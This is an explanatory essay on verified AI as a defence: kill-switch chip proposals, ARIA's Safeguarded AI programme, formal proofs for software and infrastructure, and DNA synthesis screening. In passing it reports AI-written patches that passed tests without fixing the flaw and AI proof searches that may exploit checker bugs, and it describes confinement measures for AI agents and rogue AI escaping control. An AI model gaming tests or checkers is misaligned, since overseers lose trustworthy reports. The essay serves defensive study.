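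- a steady supply of digital tokens, without which a chip stops, so that a regulator could slow or halt an AI project by issuing fewer of them.

They compare the tokens to a rare chemical that laboratory bacteria have been bred to need, so that the bacteria die if they escape.

Whoever issued the tokens would hold a great deal of power. To limit it, Tegmark and Omohundro propose voting rules, enforced by secure hardware, for changing the other rules. They also worry that the first company to build superintelligence might capture its national government. Existing chips lack the check, and a factory in a country that rejected the standard could keep making chips without it. Tegmark and Omohundro say the standards must be global, but they don't say how to treat a country that refuses them. Someone would then have to decide whether to accept the refusal or force the country to comply.

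The defensive part of their proposal could go ahead without any of this. It is fairly easy, for example, to state formally that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. They also want proofs for power grids, private messages and blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. The owners of such systems could adopt the proofs one at a time.

### The two documents of 2024

Both men joined Dalrymple the next year as co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which has a different emphasis. It describes protecting water supplies, power grids, dams, nuclear plants and communications as a particularly significant use. It suggests that cyberattacks on such infrastructure may be one of the biggest sources of catastrophic risk today. One example is an AI "software engineer" that works out what an old program was meant to do and writes a replacement with a proof that it has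 no bugs.

Prevention still appears among the examples and easy early tasks. Besides the kill-switch, Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that allocates a data centre's computing power among customers, blocks unauthorised programs and keeps the centre within any legal cap on computing set by governments. They acknowledge that technical solutions are not enough unless the whole world adopts them, but mostly leave the politics to others. Their main political argument is about cost. Testing has to start again with each new AI system, whereas specifications and proof methods can serve many systems, so developers would have less reason to skip them.

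ARIA funded the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, and Dalrymple published its first thesis in February 2024. He still wanted to end the acute risk period, but mentioned this goal only in a figure caption and an appendix on game theory. The main text starts with the commercial aim of showing, in at least one field such as grid balancing or clinical trials, that AI with guarantees could outperform existing operations, with billions of pounds to be gained from full deployment.

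Dalrymple hoped this would lead to a global scientific consensus that people can get much of what they want from frontier AI while using it only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. States and companies could then agree to use it only in that way. Those systems would eventually build "large-scale civilisational resilience" against "rogue AIs", meaning AI systems that have escaped human control, until the remaining risk was acceptable. After that, it would be safe to use superhuman AI agents without the restriction. He thought the agreement would hold if people expected the process to take less than 15 years and to yield more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. He supported this claim with a simple two-player game in the appendix.

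This is a defensive goal, with a period of agreed restraint while people build the defences. Proof has a role in both, since Dalrymple wanted the programme's open-source platform to let countries and companies check one another's certificates against international norms. He relied on incentives to draw participants in and proposed no action against those who refused to join. The specifications had also become narrower. In 2022 they were to cover the state of the world, including the effects of other people's AI, but in the 2024 thesis they were to concentrate, for the length of the programme, on harm that the verified system itself might cause. Such a proof can show that a grid controller is safe to install, but not that the grid will survive a rogue AI.

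Although the programme's goal was defensive, one strand of the work was to stay secret. It would adapt frontier models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers, and Dalrymple warned that success would make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse. He wanted a single organisation in Britain to do the work under tight security, with a board that would approve a release only if the expected benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks.

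### The change of course

ARIA never fully funded that strand. It was close to choosing a team when Dalrymple concluded that it would more likely than not choose none. In the November 2025 interview with ARIA that announced the change, he said that each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought the leading companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had planned to fund. He proposed instead to widen the programme's tools so that they could verify software and hardware as well as controllers for physical systems. He also wanted results sooner, because he expected AI to change society sooner, and information technology gives quicker feedback than power stations do.

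ARIA said at the time that its conviction in the programme's vision had not changed. In April, ARIA (2026) reported that Dalrymple had since handed the programme to Nora Ammann after almost three years in charge. In her May thesis, Ammann gave two reasons for the new direction. First, frontier AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA had moved the £18 million intended for adapting models, about 30 per cent of the budget, into the tools. Second, timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to improve society's resilience faster, starting with cybersecurity.

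The second reason removes the step the 2024 plan depended on. Without an agreement, nobody has promised to keep frontier AI inside verified systems while the defences are being built, so the defences have to cope with whatever other people build in the meantime. Ammann does not claim that they will. In the 2026 thesis, she writes about AI-written software that people can't check fast enough, AI's growing skill at cyberattack, and useful applications that organisations reject because they can't trust them. She doesn't mention rogue AIs or claim that the programme would end the acute risk period. She expects the programme to improve resilience greatly if it succeeds, but she sets no target level of risk and no deadline.

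The 2026 thesis is also the only one of these documents that is purely defensive. It would apply verification to systems whose owners would want it, such as operating systems, medical devices and water treatment, and nothing in it requires anyone else to slow down. With the secret strand gone, the programme's tools are open-source or free to reuse by default, so rivals can use them too. Dalrymple even hoped that frontier companies would train their models on the tools, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. That would spread the benefits, though it might also make the next generation of frontier models more capable.

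## How could verified AI harden software and infrastructure, and how far has it got?

Owners usually harden software by patching it. Somebody finds a flaw, the developers release a fix, and the owners install it, preferably before an attacker uses the flaw. Patching works less well when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals mentions an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. A proof can instead rule out every flaw of a given kind at once.

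### A firewall for a power station

The verified firewall that Dalrymple proposed for water systems and power grids is small, and its job is easy to describe. The example here is invented and much simpler than a real product.

A control room sends commands to a power station over the public internet, and the operator puts a small box at each end of the link. The two boxes share a secret key. The control room's box numbers each message in sequence and adds a tag, which is a short code computed from the key, the number and the message. The station's box recomputes the tag and passes the message on only if the tags match and the number is higher than the last one it accepted.

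People write the specification first. It might have four conditions:

1. The box passes on a message only if the control room sent it.
2. The box never passes on the same message twice.
3. Nothing that arrives from the internet can make the box crash or write outside its own memory.
4. If a message from the control room arrives intact and in order, the box passes it on.

Without the ban on repeats, an attacker could record the command "open breaker 7" on Monday and send it again on Friday with its valid tag. Without the last condition, a box that blocked everything would meet the specification. ARIA's sketch of a specification for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to distant computers, has a similar structure.

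AI agents then write the code and a proof that it meets the specification. For the ban on repeats, the proof works like the barrier certificate in the toy grid, by showing that a property is true at the start and stays true after every step. The property is that the numbers of the messages passed on so far form an increasing list, and that none exceeds the stored number. The list starts empty, so the property holds. If the box rejects a packet, nothing changes. If it accepts a packet numbered *n*, then *n* is higher than the stored number and therefore higher than everything in the list. The box adds *n* to the end of the list and stores it, so the property still holds. An increasing list never contains the same number twice, and the control room never gives two messages the same number, so the box never passes on the same message twice.

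Attempting a proof also exposes mistakes. Suppose an agent stores the number in 32 bits, which allow about 4.3 billion values. At 1,000 messages a second, the control room runs out of values after 50 days and starts again from zero. The station's box then rejects every message as old, and the link stops working. A month of testing would not reveal this, but no agent could complete a proof of the last condition. With 64 bits, the values last for more than 500 million years, and the specification's writers can limit the specification to that many messages.

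ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, for which ordinary language models had to write both a program and a proof. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find many proof steps automatically. The rate was 44 per cent in Verus, a proof tool for the programming language Rust, and 27 per cent in the proof language Lean. Today's models are considerably stronger. A failed attempt wastes only time and computing, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again, as Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction*.

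AI-written fixes without proofs have a worse record. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious known flaws. The models seldom repaired one fully without changing how the program behaved. They often closed only some of the routes to the flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, but requiring a proof would catch such partial fixes from any model, provided that the specification ruled out the flaw.

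### Checking the proof and installing the box

A small checker then confirms the proof, and the AI itself never runs in the power station. ARIA expects AI to put proof checkers under pressure, because a system that searches hard for any proof the checker will accept may find a bug in the checker instead of a real proof. One of its suggested projects is therefore a checker that has itself been proved correct.

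If the agents prove something about a program's human-readable source code, a faulty compiler could still turn that code into flawed machine code. Proofs about the machine code itself avoid this problem but need an exact mathematical description of the chip. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported a checked proof covering a whole Linux program in machine code for x86, the chip design in most servers and personal computers. The x86 instruction set is much harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V, a newer and simpler design that researchers often use.

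The operator can then put the boxes at the two ends of the link without changing the old equipment behind them. ARIA favours components that owners can add this way, because critical infrastructure runs on old code and can't easily be shut down for a rebuild.

Finally, somebody should test the box by attacking it. If attackers cut its power for a second, the stored number returns to zero because it was in ordinary memory, and the box accepts a replay of Monday's command to open breaker 7. The proof was valid, but the world model assumed that memory keeps its contents. The fix is to write the number to permanent storage before passing the message on. If the box passed the message on first, a power cut between the two steps would let attackers replay that message. Writing the number first can lose a message instead, so the condition that genuine messages get through needs an exception for power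 cuts.

### What gets past the proof

| Attack on the link | Does the proof exclude it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sending malformed packets to take over the box | Yes | It covers every possible packet |
| Replaying an old command | Yes, after the repair | Numbers must always increase |
| Forging a command | Only if the cryptography holds | It assumes that nobody can compute a tag without the key |
| Reading commands on their way | No | The specification does not mention secrecy |
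| Stealing the key or hijacking the control room | No | The thief's messages look genuine |
| Timing the box's replies | No | The model describes results, not time |
| Disturbing the chip with heat or voltage | No | The model assumes a chip that works |
| Flooding the link | No | The specification covers only messages that arrive |
| Coming in through an engineer's laptop inside the station | No | The proof is only about the box |

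A specification can be wrong by omission. Here, the people who wrote it worried about false commands but forgot that an eavesdropper reading the traffic could learn when the station is short of staff or fuel, and the proof would not reveal the omission.

Timing attacks exploit a side channel, a way to learn a secret from physical effects of a computation rather than from its output. Suppose the box compares a tag byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a tag whose first byte is right. An attacker who can measure the difference tries all 256 values for the first byte, keeps the slowest and moves on to the second. A 16-byte tag needs at most 4,096 tries, compared with around 10³⁸ for blind guessing. Engineers can require the comparison to take the same time for every tag, but then the world model must also describe the chip's timing.

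ARIA argues that attacks that work by sending data to running code should favour the defender, since people can in principle specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else. Its claim excludes social engineering (tricking people), wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that attacks without phishing, other trickery or compromised suppliers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the global cost of cyberattacks. If so, perfect proofs everywhere would not prevent most of the losses, although defenders could then concentrate on the remaining attacks.

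### A kernel and a helicopter

The best evidence from real attackers is about ten years old. In the 2010s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when ARIA announced that its own programme was changing course.

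One of the vehicles was the Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. At first, hackers could easily have taken it over. The HACMS engineers rebuilt its onboard software around seL4, a microkernel, and divided the software into compartments. A kernel is the core of an operating system, with full control of the machine, and a microkernel does as little as possible beyond keeping other programs apart. The hackers then had six weeks with the helicopter and more access than a real enemy could expect, including control of the compartment that ran the camera, but they couldn't get from there to the flight controls.

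The engineers had not verified all the software on board. The camera's software could still have had flaws, but the kernel isolated it from the systems that flew the helicopter. The firewall isolates a power station in the same way. The test is limited evidence, since a hostile state could spend much longer than six weeks on an attack. But the hackers knew the system well and still failed, which is better evidence than most security products have.

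Formal verification took so much labour that only a few small programs were worth verifying. ARIA puts the seL4 proof at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives a lower figure of 20 person-years, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the source code, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

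### 123 libraries in a few weeks

AI has lowered the cost of formal software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs.

The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program vast numbers of semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these tests on many open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the inputs to part of the library. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a statement about all inputs. Claude then wrote proofs in the language Rocq, and Rocq's small checker confirmed them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash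 Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

The proofs cover 239 entry points. For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not have tried them all. The guarantee applies to single-threaded programs on RISC-V chips with a fixed amount of memory, and it relies on a mathematical model of how Linux responds.

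The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reported a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

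Claude's few weeks of work on 123 libraries and the 27 person-years spent on the seL4 kernel produced very different kinds of proof, so comparing the two does not show that the problem is nearly solved. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its designers intended. Most of Claude's proofs show only that a library does not fail in certain ways when a particular test calls it. A real application may call functions that the test does not, or run the library on an x86 server, where a compiler produces different instructions. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof covers the repaired version and does not help an owner still running the old one. Anthropic also published specifications for some targets that it could not prove.

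A proof that a program never crashes can also miss logic bugs, in which the program does the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a firewall that failed to check tags would let everyone in without ever crashing. An assertion can help, such as one that checks that a file is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed, but only if somebody thought to write it.

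Claude went further in two cases. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. That description could be wrong, so it still had to be tested. Anthropic ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the ordinary one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

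Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who verify software for a living, discuss in *The proof is in the spec* an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise one of the company's own programs and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome this as a way to find bugs but deny that it shows the program is correct, because the same AI chose both the model of the program and the specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that hearing a system is formally verified doesn't inspire much confidence, since people mean such different things by the term.

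That ambiguity also makes it hard to say how much critical code remains unverified, since the answer depends on whether a proof that code won't crash counts. No sound estimate seems to exist. Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, has more than 40 million lines of code, over 4,000 times as many as seL4. At the speed of the original seL4 proof, verifying all of it would take more than 100,000 person-years. Any one machine uses only a fraction of those lines, and AI works much faster than the seL4 team did, but somebody would still have to state what all that code is supposed to do. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends codebases under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk targets, alongside other security measures that scale further and produce results sooner.

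### ARIA's builders and attackers

ARIA's call put £20 million towards building software components with proofs and attacking them. It asked for three to six building teams, with roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent attacking team, with £2 million to £3 million. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and proving a component, the attackers spend one week trying to break it, and both sides' findings inform the choice of the next target. The attackers can watch the builders' work throughout. ARIA wanted attackers because a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may leave out real attacks, as the one in the firewall example left out a power cut.

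Two of ARIA's example targets would confine AI systems themselves. The first would pass everything an AI produces, including requests to use a tool, through a fixed chain of checks. The proof would show that no path bypasses the checks, but not that the checks are adequate. The second would give each AI agent unforgeable permissions for particular files, tools and network addresses, so that an agent under an attacker's control could do only what its permissions already allowed. Both targets are related to the gatekeeper but less ambitious. They limit which actions an AI can take without predicting their effects on the world, so they need a far smaller world model.

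ARIA planned to choose the first teams by the end of July 2026 and start them on 1 September, which would put the first week of attacks in mid-October. Builders could still apply in late September, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, and its *Opportunity seeds* page still listed the programme as open in early December. The call had provided for late applications until early 2027, so this doesn't necessarily mean good teams were scarce. The attackers' reports should be more informative than any benchmark, because they will record how well AI-written proofs held up against people paid to get past them. The project ends in November 2027.

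ARIA will also judge teams on whether anyone is likely to use what they build. If a team takes no steps towards using or selling its component within a year of finishing, ARIA can pass the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code.

### Why a power station is harder than its firewall

The firewall can show that a command came from the control room, but not that carrying it out is safe. If someone hijacks the control room and orders the station to shut down during a cold night, the firewall will pass the order on. Protecting against that would require a proof about the physical plant.

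Programs are unusually easy to model because people designed every part of them. A chip's manual states what each instruction does, and a program moves from one state to the next in distinct steps. A turbine is harder to model because its speed and temperature change continuously, in ways that engineers know only approximately and that shift as the parts wear.

Software that takes measurements at intervals can also miss what a physical system does between them. Suppose a controller measures the grid's frequency once a second and finds it 0.2 hertz from its target. The frequency then drifts a further 0.4 hertz, which trips protective equipment set to act at 0.5, and returns before the next measurement. Both measurements are 0.2 hertz off target. A proof that considered only the moments of measurement would classify the grid as safe even though customers had lost power.

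Ammann wants one mathematical language that covers discrete and continuous behaviour, random disturbances and neural networks. She also proposes monitors that compare live readings with the world model and raise an alarm when the two differ. Such a monitor might detect that real generators respond more slowly than the modelled ones. This work is still at the stage of theory and tools.

Old equipment is another obstacle. A controller from the 1990s may run on a chip that nobody has described mathematically, with source code that its maker has lost. Replacing the controller means shutting down something people depend on, so owners wait until it wears out. If a utility replaced 4% of its original controllers each year, 60% of them would still be running after ten years.

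Ownership of the grid is also divided. One company may run the power stations, another the high-voltage lines and several more the local networks, while households connect their own solar panels and car chargers. Each owner can prove things about its own part only by assuming something about the others. The proof for the toy grid assumed that ordinary disturbances push the frequency by at most 0.1 hertz. If a neighbouring company connects a large data centre that raises that maximum to 0.3, three pushes of that size in the same direction take the deviation from 0.1 to 0.35, 0.475 and then 0.54, causing a blackout even though the grid's owner changed nothing and made no mistake.

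Infrastructure owners could publish limits on how much their systems will disturb one another and prove that they keep to them. Neighbours would need reason to believe that a proof describes the equipment actually in use, and owners may not want to reveal how their systems work. Ammann's thesis treats both as open research problems and suggests cryptographic methods that would let an owner show that a proof exists without disclosing its contents. For the next few years, hardening infrastructure will probably mean putting verified software around unverified equipment.

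None of this requires the agreement of other countries or rival AI companies. ARIA requires its teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so a utility in a country with no part in the programme can check and use them. Only the owners have to act, by paying for the box, fitting it and keeping the key safe.

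## Can biological defences be hardened in the same way?

Biological defences can only partly be hardened with proofs. Software is easy to model because people designed it, but nobody has a complete description of a virus or the human body. Proofs can cover some of the software and machines that biological defences depend on, but much of the protection has to come from filters, vaccines and laws.

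The difficulty starts with the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to include every future effect that matters to the safety specification, and to overestimate the danger wherever it can't be exact. This works for the toy grid, because engineers unsure how much the weather will disturb it can assume a larger disturbance. For a new virus, the model would have to allow for every way the virus might spread, mutate or harm people. A model that cautious would include viruses no defence could stop, so nobody could prove that a defence meets the specification, while a less cautious one might leave out the virus that actually arrives.

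Defenders also have far more to protect. Even if they stopped 99 per cent of attacks, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks succeeded. A software fix can reach a million computers overnight, but somebody has to make every dose of a vaccine, transport it and inject it.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory biology. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models with their safety classifiers switched off.

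Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and later calculated that they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching than by reading.

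The trial ran from late June to late August 2025. It started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, then added GPT-5 in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. Models have improved a great deal in the 16 months since, so the result is not an upper limit on how much current ones could help a novice. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

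Those physical steps give defenders an opportunity, because somebody still has to turn a design into material, whatever AI contributes to it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe DNA synthesis as the main point at which others can intercept misuse.

### Checking orders without reading them

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to their design, and some laboratories have benchtop synthesisers that print it on site. A supplier that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares each order with a list of sequences of concern, stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Mehta and Hopkins recount that in 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate checks.

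Screening raises a privacy problem because customers don't want outsiders to see their unpublished designs, and the developers of a screening system may not want outsiders to read its list of hazards. SecureDNA, a system launched in 2022, uses cryptography to compare designs with the list without revealing either.

Suppose a piece of the order corresponds to the number 5, and a key server holds a secret number, 2. The synthesiser picks a random number, 3, and sends the server 5³, which is 125. The server raises this to the power of its secret and returns 125², which is 15,625. The synthesiser then undoes its step by taking the cube root, leaving 25, or 5². The hazard database holds only entries transformed with the same secret, so it can check for 25 without receiving the 5. Anyone could work backwards from numbers this small, but the real system uses arithmetic that makes this infeasible,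 and it splits the secret among several servers.

According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), the protocol reveals nothing about the DNA order or the hazard list to the key servers, as long as everyone follows it. When an order contains no hazard, the protocol reveals to the database only the order's length and perhaps whether it overlaps with someone else's order.

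Cryptographers had proved the mathematics behind this, but the working system had a flaw their proofs did not cover. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct the protocol partly from its source code. Using a tool that finds every essentially different way a protocol can run when an attacker controls the network, they found that the login step did not verify who was communicating with the servers. This weakened the limits on how many queries each user could make, which help to keep the list secret. They designed a repair and checked it with the same tool, and SecureDNA adopted it. SecureDNA's team was less worried about the flaw, since most known hazards are already public and the team also watches for suspicious behaviour.

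A proof could also show that the synthesiser's control software never starts a job without a valid approval for that exact sequence, much as the firewall never passes on a command without a valid tag. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a stricter check, a proof that the product is safe for people. This would need a formal definition of "harmful to people" that applied to any genetic sequence, and nobody has one. Engineers can, however, specify whether a sequence matches a list.

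So even a perfect proof of the screening software would not close the gaps in the list. Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI design tools may soon make fixed lists obsolete. Defenders are responding with ordinary engineering, such as testing screeners with realistic trial orders. Google DeepMind's prototype SynthID Bio, described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, so that suppliers can tell where a design came from. It helps only with designs from tools whose makers include the mark.

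### Finding an outbreak early

Screening can't stop a natural outbreak, and it misses dangerous organisms that people make without ordering DNA. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an article in the Chinese press, 王 (2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

The next layer is surveillance. Laboratories read the genetic material in samples from patients, sewage or aircraft and look for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. Earlier detection helps because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, a system that is ten times as sensitive finds the outbreak about 13 days sooner, when it is a tenth of the size.

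A proof could show that the analysis software counts every sample and reveals nothing about individual patients. It could also bound the rate of false alarms, if ordinary samples vary as modelled. Even a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per test would give officials about two false alarms to investigate each week if 200 cities each tested weekly. No proof can ensure that an infected person's sample reaches the laboratory, or that officials act on a true alarm.

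Current systems are weakest on these practical problems. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat Covid-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring, and discuss how to finance and govern a better system. In *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that US biosecurity governance leaves the country unable to detect or respond to certain classes of threat. More sampling sites, faster laboratories and steady funding would help, and none of these requires a formal proof.

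### Masks, cleaner air and a toy epidemic

Masks and air filters come closest to the software proofs in one respect, because they block a whole class of threats without anyone having to identify the pathogen. An N95 mask must stop at least 95 per cent of test particles, and a high-efficiency (HEPA) filter at least 99.97 per cent. Ventilation is similarly general. In a room where the air mixes evenly, doubling the clean air supply halves the concentration of exhaled virus. But these figures describe the equipment, and protection is lower when people wear masks loosely or stand close together.

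Dalrymple hoped to build such facts into formal models. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted tools that would let experts who are not mathematicians model epidemics, power grids and research programmes, and connect the models. For example, a lockdown changes electricity demand, and developing a vaccine changes the course of the epidemic.

A toy model with invented figures shows what a proof about an epidemic would involve. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. Masks halve that number and cleaner air halves it again, to 0.75. Each round of infections is then three-quarters the size of the last, so an outbreak that starts with 100 people infects at most 400 on average, counting the first 100. The proof takes one line: 100 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 400.

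If each person infected with a new variant would otherwise infect five others instead of three, the same measures reduce that number only to 1.25. The tenth round of infections is then more than nine times the size of the first group. The model also assumes that people keep their masks on. A proof covering everything people might do would fail because some would take them off.

Proof is therefore of limited use in this layer. It can show, for example, that a hospital's ventilation controller never lets the airflow drop below a set level. The rest of the work is buying good equipment, fitting it properly and storing enough of it.

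### Faster vaccines

Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020. The first volunteer received a trial vaccine in March, but Western regulators did not authorise one until December. Most of that time went on testing the vaccines in people and preparing to mass-produce them, and very little on designing them. Several governments and vaccine funders have since adopted a target of developing vaccines within 100 days.

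Verified AI might shorten some of these steps, including the clinical trials that Dalrymple considered for an early demonstration. A proof could show that a trial's design has at most, say, a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a useless vaccine, if the doctors run the trial as the model assumes. It could also show that a factory controller keeps each batch within its temperature limits.

Proof can't replace vaccine trials. Proving that an untested vaccine protects people would require a trustworthy model of the human immune system, and researchers find out whether such models are right by testing vaccines in people. The most useful engineering here is designing vaccines that scientists can adapt quickly and having factories ready before an outbreak.

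### Why screening needs a law

A school that filters its air protects its pupils whatever the school next door does, but a DNA supplier that screens its orders and refuses a dangerous one achieves little if another supplier will fill it. SecureDNA's designers point out that the owner of an ordinary synthesiser can opt out of the protocol, and no software can prevent that.

Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids have a commercial reason not to screen orders, because they pay for screening while everyone benefits. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three policies, assuming that each flagged order costs €100 to investigate. It estimates the annual net benefit at €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for tying screening to research funding, and €4.6 billion for a law that binds every supplier. The law would avoid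 about €6 of harm for every euro spent, which implies annual costs of roughly €0.9 billion.

These totals depend on guesses about very rare disasters. RAND also received a gift from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that campaigns for DNA security. The ranking is more believable than the totals, because it follows from the way one unscreened supplier undermines the others.

By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those did it well, 28 per cent of suppliers would still be unreliable.

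The United States has moved furthest towards compulsion. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will apply in full from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main rules:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
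- Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST approves.

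Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that under the 2024 rules, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance.

The policy does not cover buyers without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that they do 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens. The policy also leaves out machines already in use, though it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. NIST may run short of funds for the policy, since it has a great deal to do quickly and no guaranteed budget. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend the requirement to all suppliers. GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), signed by biologists, security experts and former White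 House officials, calls for compulsory screening.

The duty to screen is weaker elsewhere. No law requires screening across the European Economic Area. The European Commission has proposed one, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect its adoption in 2027. Britain has voluntary guidance that asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes. A bill in New Zealand has stalled. China has no national rule, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined an industry group whose members promise to screen. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country is obliged to adopt it, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

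Compulsory screening is therefore a borderline case between hardening and prevention. A company that screens by choice is declining some sales. The American policy adds pressure through the terms of a grant, which a researcher can refuse, so it resembles agreed restraint, although a biologist with no other funding may not feel free to refuse. The European proposal would bind suppliers who object, so its classification is disputed for the same reason as that of a national law halting a training run.

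Screening is easier to accept than a halt to AI training because legitimate customers still get their DNA, usually with little delay, and many DNA suppliers want the law to require it. NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market, and the White House policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. A supplier willing to screen if its competitors do loses little when the law requires all of them to screen.

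National laws still apply only within a country's borders, but they can influence foreign companies that want to sell there. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers who want their business would have to follow American rules. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. Such a law would withhold American business from a foreign company that doesn't screen its orders, but wouldn't force it to screen, since it could give up its American customers and carry on as before. To make that company screen, other countries would have to persuade or coerce its government into passing a law.

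## What would stopping others with verified AI involve, and what would the proof cover?

Coercive prevention involves finding the projects that might build dangerous AI, deciding which ones to stop, interrupting those, and keeping them from starting again.

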